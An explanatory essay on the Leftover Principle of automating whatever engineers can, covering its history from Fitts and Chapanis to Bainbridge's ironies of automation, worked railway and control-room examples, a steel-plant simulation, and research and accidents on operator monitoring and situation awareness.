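# The Leftover Principle: Dividing Work Between People and Machines

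## What the Leftover Principle says and where it came from

The Leftover Principle is the rule that engineers designing a system should automate every function they can and leave the rest to people. It comes from human factors engineering, the study of how people work with machines.

Steel production is an example of the result. Automatic equipment runs the parts of the process that designers found feasible to automate, and operators handle the parts that were too complex. The operators have these tasks because the equipment could not do them, not because a designer judged that people do them well. They rely partly on know-how passed down from earlier operators. This knowledge is implicit, which makes it hard to establish whether it is sound, so Hirose (2020), in *Envisioning Emergent Behaviors of Socio-Technical Systems Based on Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, a doctoral thesis at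 Kyoto University, built a simulation to find out whether and why one piece of it works.

Three terms recur in discussions of the rule. A function is a piece of work that a system must get done, described without saying who or what does it. "Detect a coolant leak" is a function, but "the operator watches the coolant gauge" is not, because it names the performer. Function allocation means deciding which functions people perform, which machines perform and which they share. Inagaki (2018), in *機能配分* (Japanese for "function allocation"), describes it as identifying the functions a goal requires and then deciding how to divide them between people and machines. The remaining role is all the tasks left to people after automation, taken together as one job. Designers who follow the Leftover Principle consider functions one at a time, so the remaining role is a by-product of many separate decisions,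 even though the person in that role has to do all of it for a full shift.

The Idaho National Laboratory paper *Function allocation myths process and emerging methods* begins the process with two questions about the whole system: is complete automation mandatory, for instance for safety, and is it achievable? If either answer is no, designers have to divide the work between people and machines. Under the Leftover Principle, designers ask only whether automation is achievable, and they ask it about each function separately.

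### Three other ways to divide the work

The comparison rule assigns each function to whichever does it better, the person or the machine. Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) drew up its best-known form, a list of what each does well, in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*. Later writers also call the rule the compensatory principle. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, summarize it as automating a function if the machine surpasses the person and not otherwise.

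Allocation by lowest cost gives each function to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper, counting both development and operation. Inagaki points out that a person then gets even a very monotonous task whenever the machinery would cost more than the wages, as when Charlie Chaplin tightens bolts on a conveyor belt in *Modern Times*. Economists use a similar idea to explain automation rather than to prescribe it. *Automation and Task Allocation Under Asymmetric Information* (2025) describes models in which a worker or a machine can complete each task, and automation spreads as machines become cheaper or better.

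Complementarity means designing work so that people and machines support each other and do better together than either would alone. De Winter and Dodou report that its supporters object to separating and comparing people and machines, and want designers to work on the link between the two. A person and a machine may then share a function, with the balance shifting as conditions change.

The four rules can disagree about a single function, such as working out which fault has set off an alarm in a power station's control room. Suppose operators name the right fault in 92 of 100 alarms, and diagnostic software costs more than their time because the station must keep them on shift anyway. The table gives the answer under each rule for a weaker and a stronger version of the software. All figures are invented.

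| Rule | What decides the matter | Software right in 85 of 100 | Software right in 95 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leftover Principle | Whether a machine can do it | Machine | Machine |
| Comparison rule | Who does it better | Person | Machine |
| Lowest cost | Who does it more cheaply | Person | Person |
| Complementarity | How the two do best together | Both | Both |

"Both" might mean that the software lists the most likely faults with the readings that point to each, and the operator checks them against the plant. The operators' score of 92 doesn't affect the answer under either the Leftover Principle or lowest cost. Inagaki's general criticism of both rules is that a designer can apply them without considering the people who will do the work.

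The table also depends on a generous reading of "can". A designer who thinks 85 right answers in 100 is too few to count as doing the job would leave diagnosis to the operators and still be following the Leftover Principle.

### From Fitts to Hollnagel and Woods

Research on function allocation began with the 1951 report on air traffic control. Ten psychologists wrote it for the US Air Navigation Development Board to help engineers decide what men and machines should each do. They set out four possible futures for the human controller. Control might become fully automatic, with no operators, or automatic with people monitoring it. People might perform certain critical functions while machinery did most of the work. Or people might stay in charge, with better displays, communications and computers to help them.

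Fitts and colleagues did not recommend giving people whatever work was left after automation. They especially disliked having people monitor machines, because long stretches of inactivity make people inattentive, and an inattentive monitor cannot take over in an emergency. They preferred to have machines monitor people. They noted that the railways had long ago made automatic equipment primarily responsible for guarding against collisions and left men to keep traffic moving. They also wanted human tasks to be active and interesting.

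However, one passage in the report resembles the Leftover Principle because it ties the need for people to what engineers fail to do. The authors concluded that to the degree designers fail to reduce operations to preset procedures, "we need people around who can make judgments". But they also believed that people were good at judgment, so it would be a stretch to call them early supporters of the principle.

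Alphonse Chapanis, one of the ten, later said that it is reasonable to "mechanize everything that can be mechanized", the remark writers most often connect with the principle. Kitchen Soap's *A Mature Role for Automation*, a blog essay for engineers who run web services, presents this as a concession from the "godfather of Human Factors". The surrounding passage, which circulates with cuts, is more qualified. Chapanis first says that the nature of systems engineering and the economics of modern life lead engineers to automate every function they can. He acknowledges that this runs against what many human factors specialists had written, but grants that there is considerable logic to it, because machines can do a great many things faster, more reliably and with fewer errors than people, and because human labour is expensive. The quoted lines don't address whether people can do the work the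 engineers leave them.

Chapanis also did not treat the rule as the profession's method. His encyclopedia article *Engineering Psychology*, written no earlier than 1965, describes psychologists joining a large project in its study phase, before anyone builds anything, and helping decide precisely which functions go to people and which to machine components. They would have little to contribute at that stage if engineers had only to automate whatever they could. Automation was also leaving people the part of the work that psychologists understood least. According to the article, the human role becomes "more and more that of a monitor and decision maker" as systems become more automated, and psychologists had the fewest concrete recommendations to offer on human information processing and decision making.

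The name came later. R. W. Bailey's textbook *Human Performance Engineering* (1982) used the term "leftover allocation" for the strategy of automating as many functions as technology permits and assuming that people will pick up the others. Bainbridge (1983) traced a series of problems to designers who leave the operator the tasks they "cannot think how to automate". Inagaki also uses "leftover allocation", and compares it to a meal in which people get the scraps after the machine has eaten all the tasty parts. In this account, people often get troublesome work because engineers have failed to automate it. Inagaki classes leftover, lowest-cost and comparison allocation as static because the division stays fixed once the designer has made it, whereas the alternative is to decide who does what and when.

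Erik Hollnagel and David Woods helped develop cognitive systems engineering, a school that treats people and machines as one joint system. Their book *Joint Cognitive Systems* (2005) discusses the "left-over principle", along with the compensatory principle. In the passage that Kitchen Soap reproduces, they accept the argument for mechanizing everything only if somebody can guarantee that the automation will always work correctly and never suddenly need an operator's help. They consider such cases rare and doubt whether any exist. In the control-room example, neither version of the software would meet this condition, and fault diagnosis would stay with the operators.

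Hollnagel and Woods found the principle without the condition cavalier about people, since it rests only on the hope that they will manage. They divided the tasks left to people into two groups. The first includes tasks that are too infrequent or too expensive to automate, such as loading a conveyor belt, sweeping a floor or assembling small batches. The second includes tasks that are too complex, rare or irregular to automate, some of which the designers could not analyse or even imagine. The steel operators use their inherited know-how for tasks in the second group.

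Engineers can certainly build a machine that sweeps floors, so the floor-sweeping example suggests that "can be automated" usually means "can be automated at an acceptable cost". In a 2000 paper that Kitchen Soap also quotes, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens say that designers automate every subsystem where doing so brings an economic benefit, and leave the operator to manage the rest. They accept technical capability and low cost as valid reasons to automate, provided that human performance in the whole system does not suffer. The line between the Leftover Principle and allocation by lowest cost is therefore less sharp in practice than in the table above. The two still differ where a machine is feasible and affordable but a person is cheaper.

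Most people who have used the name did so to object to the principle. De Winter and Dodou recount that Hollnagel and Woods went on to reject function allocation altogether. Hirose treats the Leftover Principle as a source of problems to investigate. *Automation Should Be Like Iron Man, Not Ultron*, in Communications of the ACM, brought the name into computing and warned that the principle "requires increasingly more highly skilled humans". Of these writers, Chapanis comes closest to advocating the principle, and was defending something engineers already did. The rule as usually stated is thus largely its critics' reconstruction, and it may well be cruder than what a thoughtful engineer would say in its defence.

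### The case for automating whatever engineers can

Such a defence would probably begin with cost, as Chapanis's did. Employers pay wages every year and for every shift. A machine can keep working at night and through holidays, and nobody has to teach its function to a new operator when the old one retires. The saving also grows with scale, since a design that works at one plant can often be used at another.

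An older argument for using machines is that they are more consistent. James Watt's steam engine had a pair of weights that turned on a spindle. When the engine ran too fast, the weights swung outward and a linkage let in less steam; when it slowed, they dropped back and let in more. A person could work the valve, but could not respond to such small changes in speed or stay as attentive all day. Another argument is that machines respond faster. Fitts and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers blindfolded pilots and disoriented them in the air. The pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin levelling the aircraft once they could see their instruments again, and 1.35 seconds when they could see the ground. Fitts and colleagues note that an autopilot would have responded much more quickly.

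Fitts and colleagues did not want to turn people into monitors, but they judged that machines can generally carry out specific functions with fewer mistakes than people. When they asked whether safety in air traffic control should depend on human alertness or on automatic machines, they favored the machines. This gives the rule some moral weight where safety is at stake. A designer who leaves a function to people when a machine would do it more reliably accepts avoidable errors, which may harm passengers or patients. Anyone who wants to keep the function in human hands for the sake of a better job owes those passengers or patients an explanation.

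The last argument is that the Leftover Principle does not require a theory of human work. To apply the comparison rule properly, a designer has to know how well people perform each function, under what load and for how long. Fitts and colleagues said in 1951 that they needed much more information of this kind before they could determine the best division of labour. About ten years later, two practitioners, Swain and Wohl, reported that no adequate systematic method for allocating functions existed. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, still found little progress after more than sixty years. An engineer who follows the Leftover Principle can proceed without this information or method, because they can find out whether a machine can perform a function by building one and testing it.

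The Leftover Principle also settles cases that the comparison rule leaves open. According to de Winter and Dodou, critics have complained that Fitts's list ignores functions that people and machines perform equally well, and functions that neither performs well. Under the principle, the machine takes the first kind. The second kind goes to a person if no machine can do it acceptably, which may not be a satisfying answer but lets the design go ahead.

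A defender could add that people often cope with the work they are given. Hirose's simulation produced several explanations of why the steel operators' inherited knowledge can be effective. This is modest evidence that a remaining role nobody planned can still be workable, but it comes from one simulated case. The other arguments here all concern the functions that the machine takes over, and they could all be correct even if no person could perform the remaining role. A defence of the rule is therefore incomplete without checking that people can perform that role.

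### How learning systems move the boundary

When Fitts and colleagues compared people and machines, they warned that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future". They thought machines fell short because a machine had only as much flexibility as its designer had put into it, and the designer had to build in its rules of operation. People could recognize their own car from any angle, in any light and under any amount of dust, but engineers had not managed to build instruments that versatile.

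As long as this held, the core of the work left to people stayed fairly stable. It was work that nobody could write down as explicit rules, and pattern recognition was a standard example. Price and Pulliam, in *The Allocation of Functions in Man-Machine Systems*, praised computers for handling complex computations quickly and reliably, but found them poor substitutes for people in pattern recognition and fault diagnosis.

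With machine learning, engineers no longer have to state the rules. To build a system that finds tumours in scans, they collect many scans that doctors have already labelled, and a training program adjusts the numbers inside the model until its answers match the labels. Pattern recognition and fault diagnosis are now ordinary uses of machine learning, and engineers also apply it to work involving language, planning and judgment that earlier designers would have left to people by default.

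A division made under the Leftover Principle can therefore become outdated when the technology changes. In Inagaki's terms the method is static, but what learning systems can do keeps changing. If the control room's supplier sends an update that raises the software from 85 right answers to 95, or adds a new function, the operators' remaining role changes too, possibly without anyone having decided what it should now be. Anyone judging an existing division should probably ask when its designers last sorted the functions and what the machines could do at the time.

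Learning systems also make it harder to say what a machine "can" do. Engineers usually know a trained model's ability as a success rate on test cases, and they have no written rules to inspect to learn where it will fail. This makes it harder to give the guarantee that Hollnagel and Woods wanted. Machines can perform a growing number of functions most of the time, but there are few of these for which anyone can promise that the machine will never need help. Engineers tend to apply the rule by giving such functions to the machine, so somebody in the remaining role has to be ready for the cases it gets wrong.

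## Sorting the functions, and what the sorting misses

To find out what job the Leftover Principle gives people, a designer has to sort the functions and look at what remains. The principle has no manual of its own. The closest thing is probably a method for nuclear control rooms that Pulliam, Price and colleagues (1983) developed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in *A Methodology for Allocating Nuclear Power Plant Control Functions*. They did not support the principle, and complained that designers tend to "automate to the limits of affordable technology" without asking whether they should. In an earlier study for the US Department of Defense, the firm where most of them worked looked at systems whose designers were legally required to allocate functions. It found no case in the literature of anyone doing so in an orderly way across a whole system.

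### The procedure

A designer can get a working version of the Leftover Principle by taking the opening steps of the nuclear method and skipping most of the others:

1. List the functions the system needs, without saying who performs them. If parts of a function seem to need different treatment, split it.
2. Ask of each function whether automation is mandatory. For Pulliam and colleagues it is mandatory if the conditions would endanger a person, if the work needs speed or analysis beyond human ability, or if law or safety policy demands it.
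3. Ask whether automation is achievable. It isn't if engineers have no workable way to do it, or if the machine would cost too much, arrive too late or be too unreliable.
4. Give a machine every function for which automation is achievable.
5. Collect the other functions and give them to people.

The question about mandatory automation makes a difference only when automation is mandatory and engineers can't achieve it. For example, a valve might have to close within half a second when no affordable device can close it that fast reliably. In such cases, Pulliam and colleagues tell designers to redefine the function or find another engineering solution. A designer who strictly followed the Leftover Principle would give the valve to an operator, who couldn't close it in time either.

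The nuclear method also continues well past this point, and only a few of the 19 steps in its allocation stage resemble the Leftover Principle. Designers ask whether a person must perform the function, for instance because a law or labour agreement requires it or because people must be able to start and stop the plant. They then ask whether a person can perform it. Many of the remaining functions go to the person or the machine, whichever would clearly do better, as under the comparison rule. Where both would do well, the designers may give the work to the operators, who are on shift and being paid anyway, as long as it isn't trivial or demeaning. A team later tests the whole allocation and considers, among other things, whether the job would satisfy the person doing it.

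Designers still start from the same two questions. *Function Allocation* (2025), an Idaho National Laboratory paper that presents early findings from a review of allocation methods, applies them to a whole system. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (2025), a review of 123 sources from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, credits the questions to Pulliam and colleagues. In slides on this work, Dickerson turns the questions into a decision chart, with the Leftover Principle on one branch. If safety requires complete automation but engineers can't achieve it, designers automate every function they can. If safety doesn't require it, they first work out what people must do. One option after that is to "automate leftover tasks", so on this branch the leftovers go to machines.

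### A railway control desk

This example and its figures are fictional. Controllers work alone, in eight-hour shifts, at the traffic desk for a busy regional railway line. The railway wants to automate the desk under the Leftover Principle. Its planners list eight functions, and its engineers estimate how often the available software would perform each one acceptably. The planners decide that a machine "can" perform a function if it gets at least 95% of cases right.

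| Function | Is automation mandatory? | Acceptable results by machine | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect delays | No | 99 in 100 | Machine |
| Keep trains off occupied track | Yes, by regulation | Meets the legal safety standard | Machine |
| Set routes through junctions | No | 99 in 100 | Machine |
| Decide which train goes first after a delay | No | 96 in 100 | Machine |
| Tell drivers and stations about changes | No | 98 in 100 | Machine |
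| Close track for repair crews and reopen it | No | 90 in 100 | Person |
| Handle an accident | No | No system available | Person |
| Answer for the desk's decisions | No | A machine can't answer to an inquiry | Person |

The planners can now write the remaining role as a job description:

> The traffic controller works eight-hour shifts. The controller closes sections of track for repair crews and reopens them, usually twice a shift. If there is an accident, the controller takes charge at once, stops traffic, calls the emergency services and decides how to get passengers off stranded trains. Controllers can expect a serious accident about once in five years. The controller answers to the railway and to any official inquiry for decisions made at the desk, including those made by the software.

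Nobody would have designed this job on purpose. If each track closure takes the controller 20 minutes, the job description accounts for 40 minutes of a shift and leaves seven hours and 20 minutes empty. The controller is responsible for about 40 decisions a shift about the order of trains but makes none of them. To handle an accident, the controller must know where every train is and why, but the machine now performs all the functions that used to keep the controller informed. The planners didn't consider any of this when they sorted the functions, because each row of the table passed their own test.

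### What "can" means

The result depends heavily on the figure of 95. Suppose the planners raise it to 97. Only one row changes: the controller now decides which train goes first after a delay. At four minutes each, 40 of these decisions take 160 minutes, so the work in the job description rises from 40 minutes a shift to 200. The new description would begin quite differently:

> Traffic controller, eight-hour shifts. The controller decides the order of trains when delays bring them into conflict, about 40 times a shift.

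A change of two percentage points in a software requirement has turned a standby job into an active one. This controller still handles track closures, accidents and inquiries, but also deals with traffic throughout the shift, and would probably know much more about the traffic when an accident happens.

The planners raised the standard only for the machine. They have no figure for how often controllers choose an acceptable order of trains, and the Leftover Principle doesn't require one. If controllers manage it in 94 cases out of 100, the function goes to them under the stricter requirement even though the machine performs it better. Pulliam and colleagues guard against this by having designers make separate estimates for people and machines. They point out that machines don't necessarily do well at tasks people do badly. For example, neither is well suited to weighing many different values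 against each other.

The planners also have to say under what conditions the software must reach the threshold. Its score of 96 could be an average of 98 on ordinary days and 78 on the one day in ten when there is heavy snow or a blocked junction. With a threshold of 97, the planners could then split the function, as the second half of step 1 allows, and leave the controller to order the trains only on the bad days. In this third version of the job, the controller would do this work on about one shift in ten, when it is hardest, and would get little practice in between.

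Cost can change the table in the same way. The software for closing track scores only 90, but a supplier might offer a version that uses sensors along the line and scores 97. Whether a machine "can" close track then depends on whether the railway will pay for the sensors. If it does, the controller loses the only regular task in the original job description.

Saying "this function can be automated" doesn't mean much until somebody has specified the required reliability, the operating conditions, the budget and usually a delivery date. Those decisions may be made by accountants, regulators or the people who write a contract, and they may not realize that they are also deciding what the controller does all day. Anyone judging an existing division of work should ask for these specifications and be suspicious if nobody can supply them.

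In practice there may be no figures to supply. Pulliam and colleagues relied on expert judgment because data on how well people perform mental tasks hardly existed. They wanted a small team of engineers and human factors specialists to settle each provisional allocation in a few minutes, with a chair from outside both design groups. In the 2025 review, more than 39% of the sources still described allocation frameworks in purely qualitative terms, while nearly 25% used quantitative terms. The quantitative frameworks weren't noticeably newer than the qualitative ones.

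### The substitution assumption

The table has another problem, which better figures would not solve. When the planners give a row to the machine, they assume it can replace a person in that function without changing the rest of the work. This is the substitution assumption, which critics call the substitution myth. Hirose cites earlier researchers who argued that operators' tasks depend on one another too much for a machine to take over one in isolation.

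Pulliam and colleagues describe an automatic device in nuclear plants that keeps the coolant in part of the reactor system at a set level. When a small leak begins, the device replaces the lost coolant from the reserves. The level looks normal, so the operator may not notice anything until an alarm sounds. The operator then first tries to add coolant from the reserves, which are already empty. A list of functions would put "maintain the coolant level" and "respond to a leak" in separate rows, with only the first assigned to a machine. But the operator used to learn about leaks by maintaining the level, so automating that task has made it harder to respond to them.

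*MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (Dekker and Woods, 2002) makes the best-known general argument against the assumption. "MABA-MABA" stands for "men are better at, machines are better at", the kind of list that Fitts and colleagues drew up. Dekker and Woods argue that designers can't solve the problem by counting who does what. In their view, automation mainly changes the kind of work people do, so people have to learn new skills and ways of working. They want designers to ask instead how to make people and automation work well together. They are criticizing the comparison rule, but their argument applies equally to the Leftover Principle, since a designer who follows it also assigns functions one at a time and expects the others to stay the same.

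The railway desk shows how automation creates new tasks. If the software makes 40 train-ordering decisions a shift and gets 96% of them right, it makes an average of 1.6 mistakes a shift, which somebody has to notice. Somebody also has to enter temporary speed limits and extra trains for a football match. When the controller closes a section of track, somebody has to enter the closure and check what the software was going to do with the trains already heading there. These tasks of supervising, configuring and coordinating are not among the eight functions. Before the automation, the controller who ordered the trains also closed the track and knew about the football match, so no handover was needed and nobody thought to list one as a function.

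Even when a function is assigned entirely to a machine, a person may be left with a new task. The 2025 review gives the example of a burst tube in a nuclear plant's steam generator. Shutting down the reactor is a machine function in this design, and it will probably happen automatically, but the operator has to check that it has and shut the reactor down if it hasn't.

Dekker and Woods made an argument rather than reporting an experiment, and much of the evidence for it comes from accidents. In *On Your Watch*, Lützhöft and Dekker (2002) reconstructed the grounding of the ship Royal Majesty from the crew's perspective. They concluded that companies often introduce automation for its promised quantitative benefits, such as less workload and fewer errors, but that it also changes the nature of the crew's work. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* raises the possibility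 that problems with cockpit automation are breakdowns in coordination between pilots and machines, rather than human error or too much automation. Accident studies are good evidence that the new tasks exist and that failing at them can be serious, but they can't show how much work those tasks involve on an ordinary day or whether automation still reduces the total.

### Listing the new tasks

A designer could reasonably reply to Dekker and Woods that if automation creates the work of supervising, configuring and coordinating, planners should add these functions to the list and sort again. The Leftover Principle doesn't require the list to be short or final.

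Earlier work supports this reply. Pulliam and colleagues wrote in 1983 that "each new system creates some new tasks for the human", and they built their method to deal with this. Designers must specify what role people still have in every function given to a machine. Operators must get information about what the automatic controls are doing and for what purpose, and the controls must register when an operator has stepped in. Dickerson's slides include a similar list for programming with AI. The AI writes code and spots errors in it, and the person evaluates the code and works out how to make it verifiable. That last task is much more prominent once a machine writes the code, and Dickerson could easily include it in the list.

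On the railway desk, the planners would now have 11 functions instead of eight, and would have to apply the rule to the three new ones. One of these is supervising the ordering of trains. Suppose engineers offer a second program that catches half of the bad orders but also raises an alarm on 5 of every 100 good ones. It fails the threshold of 95, so supervision goes to the controller, who spends the seven empty hours watching software that is nearly always right. Fitts and colleagues particularly disliked this kind of job. If the railway installed the checking program anyway, as an aid, it would catch 0.8 of the 1.6 bad orders in an average shift and raise 1.9 false alarms. The controller would have to judge two or three alarms a shift, most of them false, and still look out for the bad orders that the program misses. Judging alarms is another new task, so the planners would have to sort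 the list again.

Each round will probably add less work than the one before, so at some point the planners can reasonably stop. The objection that the list never ends therefore does not refute the reply.

A harder problem is that designers have to know what the new tasks are before anyone has done them. Hirose discusses this as the "envisioned world problem", a term from Woods and Dekker. On this view, a new system is a hypothesis about how people's work will change, and designers find out whether it was right when people start using the system. By then, tests usually yield too little information and cost too much to lead to big changes. For example, controllers at the railway desk might discover that the quickest way to hold a train is to enter a false speed limit. Somebody then has to keep track of these limits and remove them. No planner would have listed that task, but a few weeks of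 trials with real controllers might reveal it. Pulliam and colleagues accept much of this. They treat every allocation as provisional, test it by reasoning while the plant exists only on paper, and recommend testing it on a mock-up or prototype once there is one.

The reply is weakest for things that aren't tasks. The old controller knew where the trains were because ordering them required it. The planners can add "know where the trains are" to the list, but a person can't do that as a separate activity, the way they can close a section of track. Pulliam and colleagues concluded the same about nuclear operators, who keep an accurate mental picture of the plant by making decisions about it and lose some of it when they only watch displays. Their remedy, which they call cognitive support, includes reviewing the functions already assigned to machines and returning some to the operators.

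At the railway desk, this could mean that the controller orders the trains at the busiest junction even though the software meets the threshold there. That may well be a good idea, but it departs from the Leftover Principle because it gives a person a function that a machine can perform. The designer's reply is therefore a better defence of listing functions than of the rule. Dekker and Woods go too far if they mean that such lists are of no use for coordination. A railway that writes down "supervise the software" at least knows that it needs a supervisor. It still has to work out how the supervisor and the software will cooperate, which it can't do by sorting the list again.

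Most specialists seem to have moved in the same direction. The 2025 review found that many papers argued against automating every task that could be automated, and that the literature overwhelmingly favoured a moderate level of automation. At that level the machine either waits for a person's approval before acting, or acts and tells the person, who has a limited time to intervene. The review counts researchers' recommendations, and many researchers may be repeating one another, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison of accident rates would be. It also left out research on driving, on the grounds that a driver's work is too different from running a nuclear plant.

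### What the steel operators know

Hirose's simulation of steel production examines something operators know that a list of functions could easily leave out. An engineer at a steel company told Hirose that operators can improve the flow of materials through a plant by adjusting the rate of direct delivery, which is the share of material that goes straight to the next production process instead of into storage. Nobody could explain systematically why the adjustment works, and experienced engineers knew that it sometimes doesn't.

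The simulation uses the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which describes a system as a network of functions that affect one another. Hirose's network has seven functions:

- importing raw materials
- transporting material between processes
- processing it
- preparing storage space
- preparing the cars that carry material
- sending material to storage
- shipping the products

Each function has 11 scores for its working conditions, such as available resources, quality of materials and timeliness. A low score for one condition can lower others, and trouble in one function can spread to the functions that depend on it. The model uses the scores to calculate how likely each function is to fail, and places it in one of four states. The states, from safest to least safe, are "strategic", "tactical", "opportunistic" and "scrambled".

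Hirose tested one scenario. At the start, more raw material arrives than the plant can handle, which the model represents by setting the resources score for importing to zero. Some time later the operators adjust the rate of direct delivery, and one score for transport rises to its maximum of 100. Hirose ran the simulation again and again with the adjustment at a different time in each run. The runs fell into three patterns:

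| Time of the adjustment | What happened |
|---|---|
| Before step 4 | The adjustment failed. Transport, storage preparation and car preparation ended in the worst state |
| Step 4 or 5 | All the functions returned to one of the two safest states |
| After step 5 | Most functions swung between better and worse states |

In the model, acting early gives the worst result because conditions in the transport function are still getting worse before step 4, and their effect on one another wipes out the improvement. By step 4 transport can't get any worse, so the adjustment holds and the recovery spreads to the other functions. But the processing function has been getting slightly worse all along, and if the operators wait beyond step 5, it recovers too slowly. The functions then compete for a limited number of cars, and an improvement in one overloads another.

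If real plants behave like this, the operators' skill lies largely in the timing. A designer listing functions would probably write "adjust the rate of direct delivery", which looks easy to automate. A machine that made the adjustment as soon as it detected too much material would act at the worst possible time. Hirose concludes that the Leftover Principle implicitly requires people to cope with this sort of complexity, although no designer has assigned them that task.

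Even a possible explanation is useful, because knowledge nobody can explain is hard to teach, and Hirose notes that many of the people in Japanese manufacturing who have it are retiring. But the simulation doesn't show that operators wait for the right moment, or that the right moment is so brief in a real plant. Its results are qualitative, and its steps don't correspond to minutes or hours. Hirose also had to set many values, including the importance of each working condition for each function, and acknowledges that this involves subjective judgment. To confirm the results, someone would have to compare when operators made the adjustment with what happened in the plant afterwards.

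If the comparison came out well, engineers could write the timing into a program. Under the Leftover Principle, they would then have to take the adjustment away from the operators, who would still handle the disturbances the program doesn't cover.

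## Testing whether people can do the tasks that remain

The railway planners wrote a job description without checking that anyone could do the job. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic reasons for thinking that people often can't. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Her argument has five steps:

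1. Designers automate what they can and leave operators an arbitrary collection of tasks, with little thought for how to support them.
2. These tasks are mainly monitoring, which means watching that the automation works properly, and takeover, which means assuming control when it doesn't.
3. Monitoring demands sustained attention to equipment on which very little happens.
4. Takeover demands skill and current knowledge of what the process is doing.
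5. Operators maintain that skill and knowledge by controlling the process, and automation has stopped them from doing so.

The operator therefore gets a job that only somebody already controlling the process could do well. When the operator has to take over, something has usually gone wrong with the process, so they have to do unusual things. Bainbridge argues that this calls for more skill and a lighter workload than average. An operator who is out of practice has less skill and more work, because they also have to correct the effects of their own clumsy actions.

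The second step doesn't hold for every remaining role. When the railway raised its threshold from 95 to 97, the controller had about 40 real decisions to make in a shift. Bainbridge allows for such cases. Operators who handle frequent alarms get plenty of practice in controlling the process, so her argument is strongest where the automation works best. Researchers have tested parts of the later steps, which are claims about human performance.

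### Watching automation that rarely fails

Bainbridge relied on laboratory studies of vigilance going back to 1950. She concluded that even a highly motivated person can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Employers sometimes make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but she pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

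*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) compared automation with constant reliability to automation whose reliability varied. After about 20 minutes, people were substantially worse at detecting failures when reliability was constant. The researchers attributed this to complacency. But when monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, regardless of whether reliability was constant or varied.

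This second result complicates Bainbridge's third step. It suggests that people can watch automation well for a while, but do worse when they also have other work and have had no reason to worry about the automation. It doesn't show that anyone could keep watch for a whole shift. An experiment has to include enough failures to measure how well people detect them, whereas an operator may go months without seeing one.

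Wickens and Kessel found that operators detected failures better when they controlled a system by hand than when they monitored an automated one, as Strauch (2017) recounts in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*. Attention may be only part of the reason, because someone who steers a system also feels it respond and can notice when the response is wrong.

Strauch, a former accident investigator at the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes three landing accidents in which pilots made the same monitoring error. In each case they believed that the automation was controlling the aircraft's speed:

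| Accident | Speed the pilots had selected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 1984 | 155 knots | The aircraft landed about 30 knots too fast and ran off the runway |
| Amsterdam, 2009 | 144 knots | Speed fell to 107 knots and the aircraft crashed |
| San Francisco, 2013 | 132 knots | The aircraft hit the edge of the runway about 20 knots too slow |

The speed control malfunctioned in the first two accidents. In the third it had switched to a mode that no longer controlled speed, and the only sign was a small visual cue. Neither the pilots nor their airline knew this could happen. Strauch uses these accidents to illustrate fading skills, but they seem to be better evidence about monitoring, because the pilots in all three didn't notice the wrong speed until it was too late to correct it.

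People also have difficulty checking a machine that is better than they are at the function. Bainbridge notes that a computer may use more information and decide faster than an operator, so the operator cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If designers brought in the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough, it is unclear why human judgment should decide which of the computer's outputs to accept.

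The usual response is to install alarms, which can relieve people of continuous watching. Bainbridge considers them essential where somebody must notice a rare event quickly. Alarms work for failures that designers anticipated, but somebody still has to notice when the alarm system itself fails and work out what an alarm means.

A whole team can fail at that last task. In 2010 an oil pipeline ruptured near Marshall, Michigan, and alarms sounded almost immediately in the control center in Edmonton, Canada. According to Strauch, the operators thought the alarms came from a break in the flow inside the pipe, which they could fix by raising the pressure. They ran the pumps twice, for nearly an hour and a half in total, which pushed more oil out through the rupture. Their supervisors agreed with the diagnosis. The team took more than 17 hours to correct it, and did so only after an employee at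 the site called. By then more than 800,000 gallons had spilled.

Better displays are another remedy. A screen can show the correct value next to the actual one, so the operator doesn't have to remember what is normal at each stage. Bainbridge doubts this will help people notice failures, because they won't watch the screen if the automation rarely fails. A computer that can calculate the correct value could also compare the two values and sound the alarm itself. Displays probably help more with diagnosis, after something else has caught the operator's attention.

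### Knowing what the process is doing

Operators build a mental picture of a plant by controlling it, and this takes time. Bainbridge says the picture contains the results of their own predictions and decisions rather than raw readings, and that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over from automation at once doesn't have that time and must act on very little information.

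Human factors specialists call this kind of knowledge situation awareness. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments to see how it changes as machines do more of the work. With more automation, people and machines together performed better in routine operation, and people's workload tended to fall. But situation awareness got worse, and so did performance when the automation failed. The harm seemed most likely once automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions.

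At the railway desk, that boundary separates software that analyses information, by predicting which trains will meet at a junction, from software that selects an action, by deciding which train goes first. The meta-analysis suggests that automating the second task is likely to reduce the controller's awareness more than automating the first, but a designer who follows the Leftover Principle would treat the two alike.

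However, automation doesn't always make people less aware. Bainbridge cites a study by Johannsen and Rouse in which pilots reported that with an autopilot they planned in less depth when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but planned more in emergencies involving the aircraft itself. The researchers suggested that the autopilot relieved pilots of steering so they could think about the problem. A machine that does the routine part of a task during an emergency may therefore help, provided it leaves the diagnosis to the person.

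Automation can also hide a problem from the person who will have to solve it. Strauch describes a Boeing 747SP that lost power in one engine at 41,000 feet. The autopilot compensated with larger and larger corrections, reached its limit, sounded an alert and disengaged. The aircraft went into a spiralling dive before the pilots understood the problem. They recovered and landed the damaged aircraft safely. Investigators faulted the captain for not monitoring the instruments properly. The reactor device that kept topping up leaking coolant had hidden a fault in much the same way.

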